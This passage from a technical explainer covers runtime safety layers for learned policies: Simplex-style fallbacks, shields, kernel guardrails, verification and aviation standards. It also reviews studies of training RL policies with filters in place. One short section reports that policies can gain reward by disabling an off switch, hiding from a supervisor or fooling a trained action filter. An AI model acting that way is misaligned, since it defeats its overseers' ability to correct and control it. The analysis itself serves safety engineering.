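A starved task also produces no events, so a monitor that only reacted to events would detect the starvation only after it ended. Monitors for time limits therefore also need a timer. According to the kernel's history log, Linux 7.1 added this monitor as an example of a new class whose conditions can include real time.

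Red Hat's *Runtime verification of the real-time kernel* describes a "reactor" that responds to a violation by logging it or, in extreme cases, shutting the system down. Neither response gives the waiting task the processor in time, so the monitor detects violations but isn't a safety layer.

To enforce a 100 ms limit on waits, a safety layer must switch to a fallback scheduler before any task reaches the limit, as in Simplex. If the layer checks all waits every 10 ms and the fallback can give every waiting task a turn within 20 ms, the layer must switch whenever a check finds a wait above 100 − 10 − 20 = 70 ms.

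### Guardrails for learned kernel policies

Saxena and colleagues propose a small language in which kernel developers can write such rules, and a compiler would turn them into monitors inside the kernel. Each "guardrail" combines a property with one or more actions. The property consists of triggers, which determine when to check, and rules, which are the conditions to check. A trigger is either a timer or a call to a particular function. In this notation, the switch to the fallback scheduler could look like this:

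```
guardrail no-starvation {
  trigger: { TIMER(start_time, 1e7) }    // every 10 ms
  rule:    { LOAD(longest_wait_ms) <= 70 }
  action:  { REPLACE(learned_scheduler, fallback_scheduler) }
}
```

`LOAD` reads a measurement from a store that all guardrails share. Saxena and colleagues separate triggers from rules so that developers can change how often a check runs without rewriting its condition. This is convenient for rules about averages but risky for hard constraints. If someone lengthened the timer to 50 ms to save processor time, they would also have to lower the 70 in the rule to 30, and nothing in the notation links the two numbers.

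The proposal covers six kinds of property:

| Property | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | Inputs resemble the training data | Compare their range with the range in training |
| Robust decisions | Similar inputs lead to similar outputs | Noise barely affects a network controller |
| Legal outputs | Outputs stay within fixed bounds | A memory allocation fits in free memory |
| Decision quality | Results are good enough | A cache policy beats random choices |
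| Overhead | The model saves more time than it uses | Compare its running time with the gain |
| Fairness and liveness | The system meets its general goals | No task waits too long |

A check for legal outputs can stop an illegal decision before it takes effect. Checks on decision quality or overhead need measurements over time, so they detect a problem only after the policy has made some bad decisions.

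There are four kinds of response. `REPORT` records what happened, `REPLACE` swaps the learned policy for a trusted one, `RETRAIN` starts training on newer data, and `DEPRIORITIZE` lowers the priority of some tasks or kills them to free resources. Retraining happens offline and takes effect later. Saxena and colleagues warn that a malicious program could trigger retraining repeatedly.

One guardrail was tested on LinnOS, a learned model that predicts whether a flash drive will answer a request quickly. If the model predicts a slow answer, the system sends the request to another drive with the same data. A "false submit" is a request that goes to a slow drive because the model wrongly predicted a fast answer. Once a second, the guardrail checked the rate of false submits and switched the model off if the rate was above 5%.

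In the test, the guardrail fired partway through, and average storage delays then fell below those of LinnOS without a guardrail. Saxena and colleagues plot the two curves but give no figure for the improvement, so the test shows that the mechanism works but gives little evidence of how much it helps. The guardrail has no condition for switching the model back on. While the model is off, it makes no submissions to measure, so the operator would have to run it in shadow mode to find out whether it had recovered.

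### Three things to verify

"Verified" can mean that the rule expresses the requirement, that the safety layer enforces the rule, or that the model the layer relies on matches the system. A shield that is correct by construction is guaranteed to enforce its rule in the model, but the rule may still be wrong or the model inaccurate.

Engineers check these claims in four main ways. A proof can cover systems of any size. In model checking, a program searches every reachable state of a finite model. Reachability analysis computes a region that contains every state a continuous system can enter. Testing runs the real software or equipment on selected cases.

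| Method | Does the rule express the requirement? | Does the layer enforce the rule? | Does the model match the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Derives consequences for people to judge | Can cover any number of tasks | Makes the assumptions explicit |
| Model checking | Finds runs that the rule permits but nobody wants | Covers every state of a finite model | Can compare a simple model with a detailed one |
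| Reachability analysis | Shows the extremes that the rule permits | Covers continuous states and bounded disturbances | Predicts ranges to compare with measurements |
| Testing | Gives people concrete examples to judge | Finds mistakes in the code that actually runs | Observes the real system |

For the waiting rule, an engineer could ask a model checker for a run that obeys the formula but gives some task less than 2% of the processor. It would return a pattern like 1 ms of running and 99 ms of waiting. No tool can determine whether that is acceptable, because the answer depends on what the operator wants. If it isn't, the engineer could add a rule giving any task that is ready or running for a full second at least 50 ms of that second. One processor can do this for at most 20 such tasks, so the new rule would also have to limit their number.

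Of the three questions, it is easiest to settle mathematically whether the layer enforces the rule. The earlier argument for serving the longest-waiting queue holds for any number of queues that passes its test, and a model checker could confirm the three-queue case by checking all 64 states. But both methods apply only to a description of the layer. The running program may store waiting times in a variable that is too small or skip a queue because of a typo, so engineers also need to test the code or prove it correct.

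The hardest part is establishing that the model matches the system. Saxena and colleagues point out that models of an operating system are difficult to build and only approximate it, so even a verified policy needs monitoring while it runs. Tests can show that a model is wrong, but they can't fully confirm it. Even if the kernel switches between tasks in under 1 ms 10,000 times, the next switch may take 50 ms.

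In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) built shields for a simulated car. Their model used positions 2 metres apart and speeds 1 metre per second apart, whereas the simulator moved the car continuously. To compensate for this mismatch, they made the model overestimate acceleration and underestimate braking. In tests with pedestrians, rounding errors still occasionally put the car into states where the shield permitted no action. The car never broke the safety rule, but the safety proof does not apply in those states.

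### Shielding only where verification fails

A verifier can also check the learned policy itself, which can be useful even if the policy isn't safe everywhere. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024), the verifier finds the inputs on which the policy is safe, and the shield runs only on the others.

Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 policies to reach a target in a simple two-dimensional world without hitting obstacles, and selected the best five. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, yet a verifier found inputs for which each would act unsafely. Later measurements without a shield recorded collision rates of 0.21–0.62%. A conventional shield prevented every collision but checked 1,000 formulas at each step, so an episode took 31 to 40 times as long to compute. The override rate was only 5–11%, so most of this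 checking did not change the policies' actions.

Their alternative works as follows:

1. A program divides the range of possible inputs into boxes and tests random inputs from each. If it finds an unsafe action, it either divides the box further or marks it as unsafe. If it finds none, it marks the box as probably safe.
2. An exact verifier examines each probably safe box. If it finds a counterexample, the box becomes unsafe.
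3. A clustering program merges the unsafe boxes, of which there were about 60,000 on average, so that the system can quickly tell whether an input lies in one. The merged boxes may include some safe inputs.
4. When the policy runs, the shield checks its action only if the input lies in an unsafe box.

Merging adds some time but doesn't affect safety, since it can only make the shield run more often. The table shows the ranges over five policies for each task. The second task was robot navigation without a map.

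| | Two-dimensional world | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions for which the shield ran | 28.6–44.5% | 1.3–61.7% |
| Computing time with a full shield | 31.1–40.0 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Computing time with the new method | 13.1–21.5 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
| Time saved | 40.7–64.8% | 20.5–71.1% |

For robot navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the exact verification in step 2 to save time. The largest saving, 71.1%, therefore comes with a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. Exact verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy in the simpler world, where the saving was at most 64.8%.

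*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) extends the idea to robots that use large models to interpret images and instructions. The large model passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also reads the safety sensors and chooses the action. Verification covers only the small network and requires a safe action for every possible list of numbers, so a hallucination in the large model can't invalidate the result.

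| Task | Inputs certified as safe | Violations without a shield | Override rate | Success without / with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional playground | 99.4% | 0% | 0.09% | 100% / 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0.12% | 73.1% / 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, ready-made model | 91.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% | 80.1% / 68.2% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0.74% | 89.6% / 87.2% |

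With the shield, no policy broke a safety rule in these simulations. The paper calls the performance loss small, which is fair for three of the four policies but not for the ready-made model, whose success rate fell by 12 percentage points.

Corsi, Kim and Fox used only the sampling method, without an exact verifier. They aimed for 99.99% confidence that at most a fraction $\rho = 0.005$ of the certified inputs was actually unsafe. They prove that the share of steps with a violation, $\beta$, then satisfies

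$$\beta \le \rho\,d\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the certified share of all inputs, and $d$ measures how much the robot concentrates on its most common inputs. If it encounters all inputs equally often, $d$ is 1. For the indoor robot with the custom model, the bound is then about 0.4%. If some inputs are 20 times as common as under an even spread, the bound rises to 7.9%. Real rooms produce only a few of the possible combinations of sensor readings, so $d$ is probably large and the bound weak. The clean results in simulation are better evidence of safety here than the bound is.

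They also tested a version on a physical robot. The robot had no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield, but collided in 27.8% of episodes without it. It reached its target 61.1% of the time in both cases. The shield seems to have helped, but with only 18 episodes, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15% at 95% confidence.

### How a proved layer can still fail

The certificate for the physical robot depends on the safety sensors being properly calibrated. If a safety layer forbids forward movement when an obstacle is within 30 centimetres, but the sensor overestimates distances by 10 centimetres, the robot can get within 20 centimetres of the obstacle. If the designer knows that 10 centimetres is the largest possible error, raising the threshold to 40 centimetres corrects for it.

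A margin doesn't help with objects that the sensors miss. The simulated indoor robot measures distance along 11 rays that cover 180 degrees, so the rays are about 18 degrees apart if they are evenly spaced. At 30 centimetres from the robot, neighbouring rays are about 9 centimetres apart, enough for a chair leg to fit between them. The robot could therefore hit the chair even if every reading were accurate and every theorem about the readings were true.

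Delay causes a different problem, because the system keeps moving while the layer receives its measurements and computes. A car at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres during a half-second delay. Cano Córdoba and colleagues build shields for a stated maximum delay. The shield starts from the last state it observed, applies the actions taken since then and works out every state the system could now be in. It permits an action only if the system could still be kept safe afterwards, whichever of those states it is in.

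In the three-queue example, a known delay would be harmless if the server never stalled, because the shield could calculate the present state from the actions already taken. A delay causes trouble when other people or machines may have acted in the meantime. In one simulation, a robot collected treasures while avoiding a child who chased it. The table gives averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps under one of two rules for choosing substitute actions.

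| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Treasures collected | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |

A delay of three steps reduced the robot's treasures by 37%. The guarantee no longer holds if the real delay exceeds the stated maximum, so engineers need an upper limit on the layer's computing time as well as on the sensors' delay.

Actuators can also do less than the model assumes. In Cano Córdoba and colleagues' model, braking slows the car by 2 metres per second every second. From a speed $v$ with deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is $v^2/2a$, or 100 metres from 20 metres per second. Suppose a shield starts braking exactly 100 metres before an obstacle, but worn brakes achieve only 1.6. The car will hit the obstacle at

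$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 1.6 \times 100} \approx 8.9 \text{ metres per second}$$

A designer can avoid this by assuming weak brakes, but the shield is then conservative. If the brakes can achieve 8 m/s², the car needs only 25 metres to stop, and the shield brakes 75 metres too early.

### When two rules conflict

A layer can also fail because its rules can't all be met at once. Suppose a task has waited 90 ms, and the kernel can't interrupt the work ahead of it, which needs another 30 million processor cycles. A rule that limits waits to 100 ms then requires the processor to run at 3 gigahertz or more. But the chip is hot, and a thermal rule limits it to 2 gigahertz, so no speed satisfies both rules.

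Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, look for such conflicts before deployment. They distinguish two properties of a set of rules $\varphi$. In the simplest case, where the rules concern only the current state $s$ and action $a$, these are

$$\text{satisfiable: } \exists s\, \exists a\; \varphi(s,a) \qquad\qquad \text{realizable: } \forall s\, \exists a\; \varphi(s,a)$$

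The two processor rules are satisfiable together, since a cool chip can run at 3 gigahertz, but they aren't realizable, because the chip may be hot when a task becomes urgent. A safety layer needs realizable rules because it doesn't determine which states occur.

Shields for finite models already check that a safe action exists, because the program deletes states without one. Kim, Corsi and colleagues extend this check to continuous quantities such as speed, and to some rules about the past, such as not returning to a place within a fixed number of steps. No procedure is guaranteed to finish the check for their full rule language, so they restrict the language to cases where the current state and action determine the next values that the rules refer to.

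If the check fails, the best remedy is to change the system. For example, the kernel could split uninterruptible work into pieces of at most 10 million cycles. Each piece would take at most 5 ms at 2 GHz, so the kernel could give the processor to the waiting task in time.

Where no such change is possible, the designer can rank the rules. Arnström and Garofalo (2025), in *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control*, define the result precisely. Let $Z_1$ be the set of actions that satisfy the more important rule, and let $V_2(z)$ measure how far action $z$ breaks the less important one. The permitted actions are then

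$$\arg\min_{z \in Z_1} V_2(z)$$

If some actions satisfy both rules, exactly those actions are permitted. Otherwise, the permitted actions satisfy the more important rule and break the other as little as possible. With more rules, the designer repeats the calculation down the list.

Suppose there is also an energy rule that the processor should run at no more than 1 gigahertz. The order then determines the speed:

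| Priority, highest first | Speed | Task's total wait | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal, waiting, energy | 2 GHz | 105 ms | Waiting, energy |
| Thermal, energy, waiting | 1 GHz | 120 ms | Waiting |
| Waiting, thermal, energy | 3 GHz | 100 ms | Thermal, energy |

The first order is reasonable if heat can damage the chip and a late task is worse than a higher electricity bill. Penalties could give a worse compromise. For example, equal penalties on the squared thermal and waiting violations would make 2.5 gigahertz the best speed, even though that speed breaks both rules.

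Arnström and Garofalo used their method to resolve conflicts between six levels of rules in a self-driving application. They suggest ranking collision avoidance above staying on the road, and staying on the road above the speed limit. *PoSafeNet* (2026) similarly ranks lane boundaries and obstacles above keeping to the centre of the lane and regulating speed.

In the processor example, ranking the thermal rule first means the waiting limit is no longer a hard constraint. The waiting requirement should therefore have an exception for times when the thermal limit is in force. Otherwise, the monitor would report a violation whenever the layer correctly slowed the processor.

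Some conflicts between guardrails appear only over time. Saxena and colleagues warn that several guardrails can form a feedback loop in which preventing one violation causes another. One guardrail might replace a scheduler because tasks wait too long, and another might restore it because the replacement completes too little work. Checking states one at a time could miss this loop, so designers need to analyse or test the guardrails together.

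### What standards require

Aviation has a standard for this kind of layer, ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It covers aircraft with complex functions that are hard to certify by conventional methods. ASTM wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft, and it is still the active edition.

The ASTM standard uses an arrangement much like Simplex. An input manager handles the data, a safety monitor checks whether the aircraft is within its safe boundaries, and a switch can transfer control from the complex function to a recovery function. A human may perform either function. ASTM presents this "run-time assurance" as an alternative to design-time assurance, so the learned policy doesn't need the evidence that conventional aircraft software would need.

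The layer does need such evidence. Developers use the standard to write requirements for the layer, add these to the specification of the larger system, and then verify and validate them. A safety assessment determines how rigorously each component must be developed, so the standard sets no single failure rate for all layers. It includes requirements for finding the safe boundaries and an example of how to treat timing and latency, but leaves the integration of hardware and software to other processes.

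According to ASTM, developers can also update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. Verification-guided shielding would lose much of this benefit, because developers would have to verify the network again after every retraining.

European aviation rules are less settled. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. EUROCAE, which develops aviation standards, still lists ED-324, its document on developing and assuring aircraft systems with machine learning, as a draft, with publication targeted for 31 December 2026.

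Outside aviation, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers the use of conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. It is a technical report that gives designers guidance on risks and methods but no test to pass. ISO/IEC is also preparing a technical specification on the subject, TS 22440, and the comment period for its part on examples closed in April 2026.

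These documents cover aircraft and equipment that can injure people. None of them sets a comparable standard for an ordinary data-centre scheduler, so its operator has to decide how much evidence a waiting limit needs.

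## What happens when a policy is trained with the layer in place

Engineers can add a safety layer to a finished policy or keep one in place throughout training. Training with the layer prevents accidents while the policy explores, but the policy learns in a system where its worst proposals have no consequences. Huang and Ontañón's game-playing policy and Yun and colleagues' policy for simulated aircraft both performed much worse without the layers they had trained with. A policy is dependent on a layer if it trained with the layer and performs badly without it.

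### What to record after an override

After an override, either the proposed or the executed action could go into the training record. In the cooling example, where the barrier filter raises a proposed rate of 0.7 to 1.0, the designer has three main options:

| Record | Entry | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 0.7, with the reward that 1.0 earned | No reason to stop proposing 0.7 |
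| Proposal with a penalty | 0.7, with that reward minus a penalty | Proposals move towards what the layer accepts |
| Executed action | 1.0, with the reward it earned | Information about 1.0 but none about 0.7 |

Recording the policy's proposed action for training treats the layer as part of the system. The learning algorithm stays the same, but different proposals can earn the same reward because the layer corrects them to the same action, a problem called action aliasing. Adding a penalty for the correction distinguishes these proposals. For example, if the layer corrects proposals of 0.7 and 0.9 to 1.0 and the penalty is the square of the correction, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.01.

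Other designs treat the layer as the last step of the policy, and training differentiates through it to calculate how the executed action changes with the proposal. Ties, where different proposals lead to the same executed action, then do more harm because they can leave the update without a direction. Raising the proposal from 0.7 to 0.8, for example, leaves the executed action at 1.0, so the derivative is zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* proves that both designs have the same best achievable value under mild assumptions. In its experiments, ties did more damage when training differentiated through the layer, but a suitable penalty removed that disadvantage.

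Recording the executed action causes a different problem for algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from the current policy's own choices. Their updates depend on how likely the policy was to choose the recorded action. If the layer chose that action, the update wrongly treats it as the policy's choice. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) therefore require recording the action the policy proposed, not the one executed, for these algorithms. They allow recording either action for algorithms that can learn from another controller's actions.

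Q-learning, the value-based method behind Aegis's network, is one of those. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that when Q-learning records executed actions, it converges to the policy that would be best without overrides. Suppose a delivery robot can take a long route worth 8 or a short one worth 10, but a supervisor stops it on half of its short-route trips, which are then worth 0. An algorithm that compares only total rewards values the short route at 5 and chooses the long one. Q-learning records the stop as a separate action with a value of 0 and still values the short route at 10, because its update assumes the best action at each later step, whatever the supervisor does.

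Ignoring the supervisor is useful if the supervisor will be absent after training, but if the supervisor stays, the robot loses half of its trips. A hard layer also interferes with Q-learning, which converges only if it keeps trying every action. The layer never executes the forbidden actions, so the record contains no results for them.

Algorithms that adapt to overrides can do so in unwanted ways. Langlois and Everitt point out that a policy can gain reward by disabling an off switch or hiding from a supervisor, and cite an experiment in which a policy learned to fool a trained action filter. The load-balancing policy that could benefit from filling a queue to trigger its fallback had a similar incentive.

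### 880 policies with the layer on and off

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the main early test of whether policies come to depend on the layer, in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 policies, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, layer and record, and tested each with the layer on and off. One task was balancing a pendulum. In the others, a simulated spacecraft had to approach a target in two or three dimensions and arrive at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The layer enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer.

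The four layers were two Simplex designs and two barrier filters. One of each type used a formula for the safe set, and the other simulated the backup controller to see whether it could still recover.

The table shows the percentage of successful dockings in two dimensions for policies trained with PPO. In each cell, the first number is with the layer on and the second is with it off.

| Training | Simplex, formula | Simplex, simulation | Barrier, formula | Barrier, simulation |
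|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer, no penalty | 60 / 47 | 73 / 27 | 61 / 37 | 49 / 20 |
| No layer, penalty for speeding | 67 / 68 | 91 / 93 | 68 / 69 | 78 / 76 |
| Layer, proposal recorded | 85 / 83 | 92 / 34 | 96 / 23 | 96 / 19 |
| Layer, proposal with penalty | 88 / 89 | 73 / 46 | 93 / 80 | 95 / 77 |
| Layer, executed action recorded | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies sometimes become dependent on the layer. In their clearest example, performance fell from 92% to 34% without it. This doesn't prove that training with the layer caused the fall, because policies that had never trained with that layer also did much worse without it, falling from 73% to 27%. The layer helps any policy that tends to go too fast.

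A better test compares policies with the layer off. The four groups in the first row trained without any layer, apparently under identical conditions, and docked in 20–47% of runs. Three of the four groups in the third row are in or near that range, so most policies trained with the layer did about as poorly without it as policies that never had one. The policies trained with a penalty for speeding did far better.

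However, each override subtracted only 0.001 from the reward, while each step over the speed limit subtracted at least 0.1. Docking earned 1, so a hundred overrides cancelled only a tenth of that reward. With the simulation-based Simplex layer, policies trained with the override penalty still averaged 108 overrides per run.

Hamilton and colleagues recommend the formula-based Simplex layer for training, and policies trained with it seem not to depend on it. The evidence for this is much better when training also included a penalty. With the layer off, those policies were speeding on about 1 of 703 steps in an average run. Policies trained without the penalty were speeding on 155 of 230 steps, which their success rate does not reveal. Even with the layer on, they averaged a return of −22.5, which is possible only if they often broke the speed limit anyway. They lost little when the layer was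 off because it had not been restraining them properly.

Hamilton and colleagues also report less dependence on the layer with SAC, the other algorithm they tested. The SAC policies rarely docked even with the layer on, so removing it could not lower their success rate much. Their returns still fell sharply, for example from 0.5 to −49 when the simulation-based Simplex layer was removed.

### Clearer cases of dependence

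A slightly earlier experiment did find that training with a layer made policies perform worse once it was removed. *ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar et al., 2020) trained policies to drive a simulated car past pedestrians, with a filter that corrected only the steering. Each policy then drove 200 test runs.

| Training | Runs with a collision, filter on | Runs with a collision, filter off |
|---|---|---|
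| Without the filter | 0% | 8.5% |
| With the filter | 0% | 44% |

The policy trained without the filter collided often enough to learn to avoid pedestrians, while the other collided only three times in all its training. The filter also sent the car towards the kerb when it steered away from pedestrians. After training, the policy with the filter hit the kerb in 30% of runs, compared with 8% for the policy without it. Ferlez and colleagues trained only one policy of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

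Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues repeated their training with five seeds and varied the penalty for corrections. A simulated drone had to follow a figure-eight whose ends lay slightly outside the permitted area. The return, which has a maximum of 250, measures how closely the drone followed the path. The last column measures how abruptly the drone's commands changed with the filter on.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Abruptness |
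|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| Without filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| With filter, correction penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| With filter, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| With filter, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| With filter, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

At the two lower weights, the policies could hardly follow the path without the filter. A weight of 10 removed that dependence and reduced the return with the filter on by less than 2%, but every group still broke limits without the filter.

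### Why a perfect filter need not cost performance

Many researchers have assumed that a filter limits how good a policy can become. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter doesn't. They start by writing the filter into the decision process. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes $a$ in state $s$, the filtered process has the transitions and rewards

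$$P_\phi(s'|s,a) = P(s'|s,\phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a))$$

This corresponds to recording the proposal without a penalty. A filter is perfect if it always executes a safe action and never changes a proposal that is already safe. An action counts as safe if it is certain to keep the system in the largest safe set. The theorem has three parts:

1. Every run stays safe, including during training.
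2. An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary decision processes also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy's value in the filtered process is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, then the same policy, run with the same filter, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy for the real system.

The first part follows from the definition of the filter. The second holds because the filtered process is an ordinary decision process with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards. The third is the important one, and a single state with three actions illustrates it. Suppose A is unsafe, while B and C are safe and yield total future rewards of 4 and 3, respectively. The filter replaces forbidden proposals with C.

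| Proposal | Value with a perfect filter | Value if the filter also forbids B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

With the perfect filter, the best proposal is worth 4, exactly as much as the best safe action. The general proof uses the same comparison:

1. The filter turns every proposal into a safe action, and the policy can obtain any safe action by proposing it. The best result over all proposals therefore equals the best result over safe actions:

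$$\max_{a}\Big\{r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\Big\} = \max_{a \text{ safe}}\Big\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\Big\}$$

2. The best values in the filtered process satisfy the equation with the left-hand side, and the best safe values satisfy the one with the right-hand side. The equations are the same, and discounting ensures that they have only one solution, so the values are equal in every safe state.
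3. After training, the policy and filter together produce the same actions with the same probabilities as they did in the filtered process. Any shortfall $\varepsilon$ therefore stays the same.

If the filter replaced A with B instead of C, proposing A would also be worth 4, and a policy that always proposed A would be optimal. An optimal policy can therefore have a high override rate.

### What the theorem assumes

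The assumption that the filter is perfect is hard to meet. If the filter is too strict, the runs stay safe, but the policy is only the best of those the filter permits. In the last column of the table, the value drops from 4 to 3, and more training cannot recover the difference. Many practical filters are too strict, including the barrier filter in the cooling example. In an extreme case from Hamilton and colleagues, a simulation-based barrier filter for three-dimensional docking changed the action at every step, and policies docked in 3% of runs with the filter, compared with 80% without it. If a filter is too loose, the safety guarantee fails.

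Training must also start in a safe state, because some states, such as (0, 3, 3) in the three-queue example, leave the filter with no safe action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues draw random starting states and keep only those from which the filter can find a safe plan.

Finally, the system, the rewards and the filter must not change over time. If a car's brakes wear out, both the filter's safe set and the policy's learned values become wrong. In *FAITH*, the filter learns from new data while the policy trains, so the policy learns in a changing system. The theorem would apply once the filter stopped changing, if the final filter were perfect.

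The theorem also covers only the outcome of training, not how quickly training reaches it. The algorithm still has to explore enough to converge, and convergence proofs generally cover simpler methods than the large networks used in practice.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two Safety Gymnasium tasks. In one, a simulated car had to reach a goal without touching pillars or walls. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square of walls. The state had too many variables to compute the safe set exactly, so they trained a fallback policy and a network that estimated safety. One filter used only the network's estimate. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action if the car could slow almost to a standstill.

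With five seeds per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations during training. The filter based on the network's estimate allowed some, but fewer than either of the two unfiltered methods did. Final returns with both filters were at least as high as without one. On the circle task, training with the simulating filter was much faster and reached a higher return, probably because without the filter, driving fast near a wall ends many training runs early.

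These results are consistent with the theorem but don't test it closely. Neither filter was perfect, and the experiments compared against other trained policies rather than the best safe policy, which nobody knows for these tasks. The results are more useful as evidence that an imperfect filter can reduce performance only slightly when the task offers safe alternatives.

### Repeated overrides and oscillation

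Reports that filters harm performance mostly concern policies trained without one. For example, the drone's path leads out of the permitted area, so a policy trained without the filter keeps steering towards the boundary. The filter pushes the drone back, the policy steers it out again, and the commands swing back and forth. In the drone table, adding the filter after training reduced the unpenalised policy's return from 222.1 to 200.2 and produced the most abrupt commands of all. The theorem covers only policies trained with the same filter, so this result doesn't contradict it.

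Training with the filter doesn't necessarily eliminate oscillation. If the reward doesn't penalize abrupt commands, an optimal policy may produce them. A penalty on corrections seems to help, since commands in the table became smoother as the penalty's weight rose.

With a perfect filter, such a penalty does not lower the best return a policy can achieve. The best safe policy can propose its safe actions directly and avoid the penalty, and no other policy can do better. This is true for any positive weight, whereas a penalty for accidents works only if it is large enough. The drone's return still fell at a weight of 100. Its filter allowed for model errors, so it rejected some safe actions, and a heavy penalty can also make training harder.

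Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' full method combines filtering, the penalty and safe starting states. It reduced violations during simulated training from 82.8% of steps to 0.22%. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution. Each training step took about five times as long, but the policies needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200.

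Each of several policies also flew a real drone five times. The average return was 316.1 for the full method with a weight of 1 and 263.5 for a policy trained without a filter or penalty. A policy trained without the filter but with a penalty for violations reached 311.7, and its commands were smoother than the full method's. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning where the limits were, which doesn't require a filter during training.

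Work from 2026 tries to train the policy to account for the safety filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* adds an "anticipation loss", which pulls each proposed action towards the one the filter would execute. *FAITH* adds no safety term to the policy's reward and relies on training through the filter to adapt the policy to overrides.

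Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, also used no penalty. They trained four-legged robots for a game in which each robot tries to cross the other's line without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. They extended the theorem to such games, showing that if both players' filters are perfect, any equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe strategies. They compared policies trained with a learned filter against four kinds of policy trained without one, then tested those four again with the same filter added.

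In simulated games between equal robots, the policies trained with the filter won 76.5% of the time and stayed safe in 90.0% of games. Adding the filter to one of the other methods after training raised its share of safe games from 69.1% to 91.5%, but it won only 44.6%. In a second game, with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter after training reduced the win rate of the best unfiltered method from 68.1% to 46.0%. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter interrupts their play, while policies trained with it learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. The win rates fit this explanation but don't measure overrides directly.

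### When dependence matters

A policy's dependence on the layer is harmless if the layer is a permanent part of the controller. For example, a factory scheduler that relies on a mask to reject jobs whose parts aren't ready doesn't need to learn that rule, because the policy and mask always run together and only their joint performance matters.

Whether a policy was trained with the layer matters if the layer might be absent in operation. If Ferlez and colleagues' filter failed on 1% of runs, the policy trained with it would collide in about one run in 230, compared with one in 1,200 for the policy trained without it. Operators who expect such failures can penalize the layer's corrections during training, or make the system stop whenever the layer fails.

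Changing the layer after training can also make a policy perform worse. In the three-action example, a policy may learn to propose A because the filter replaces it with B. If an engineer then installs an equally perfect filter that replaces A with C, the value drops from 4 to 3. Tighter limits or a new fallback could have the same effect, so the policy may need more training afterward. Errors in the layer's model are also more dangerous when a policy often relies on corrections, because the policy has not learned to keep a safety margin of its own.

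Some designers hope that a policy trained with the layer will learn to act safely, so that they can then remove the layer. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee applies to the filtered action, so it doesn't carry over to the policy when the shield is removed. The paper's method instead alternates between improving performance and training the network to reproduce corrected actions. This can make the policy itself safer, but the method's guarantee covers only the states in the training data. Where a limit must hold in every state, the layer has to stay unless someone can verify the policy without it.

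## What the frequency of overrides measures

While a safety layer stays in place, software can count its overrides without needing a simulator or waiting for an accident. Engineers often read the count as a measure of the gap between the policy and the requirement. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) states that "low intervention rates indicate successful internalization of safe behavior" and that excessive overrides signal a poor match. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) makes a weaker claim, that a high rate indicates a mismatch between the policy and the shield. This is easier to defend, because a shield can be stricter or looser than the requirement it is meant to enforce.

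### Rate, size and cause

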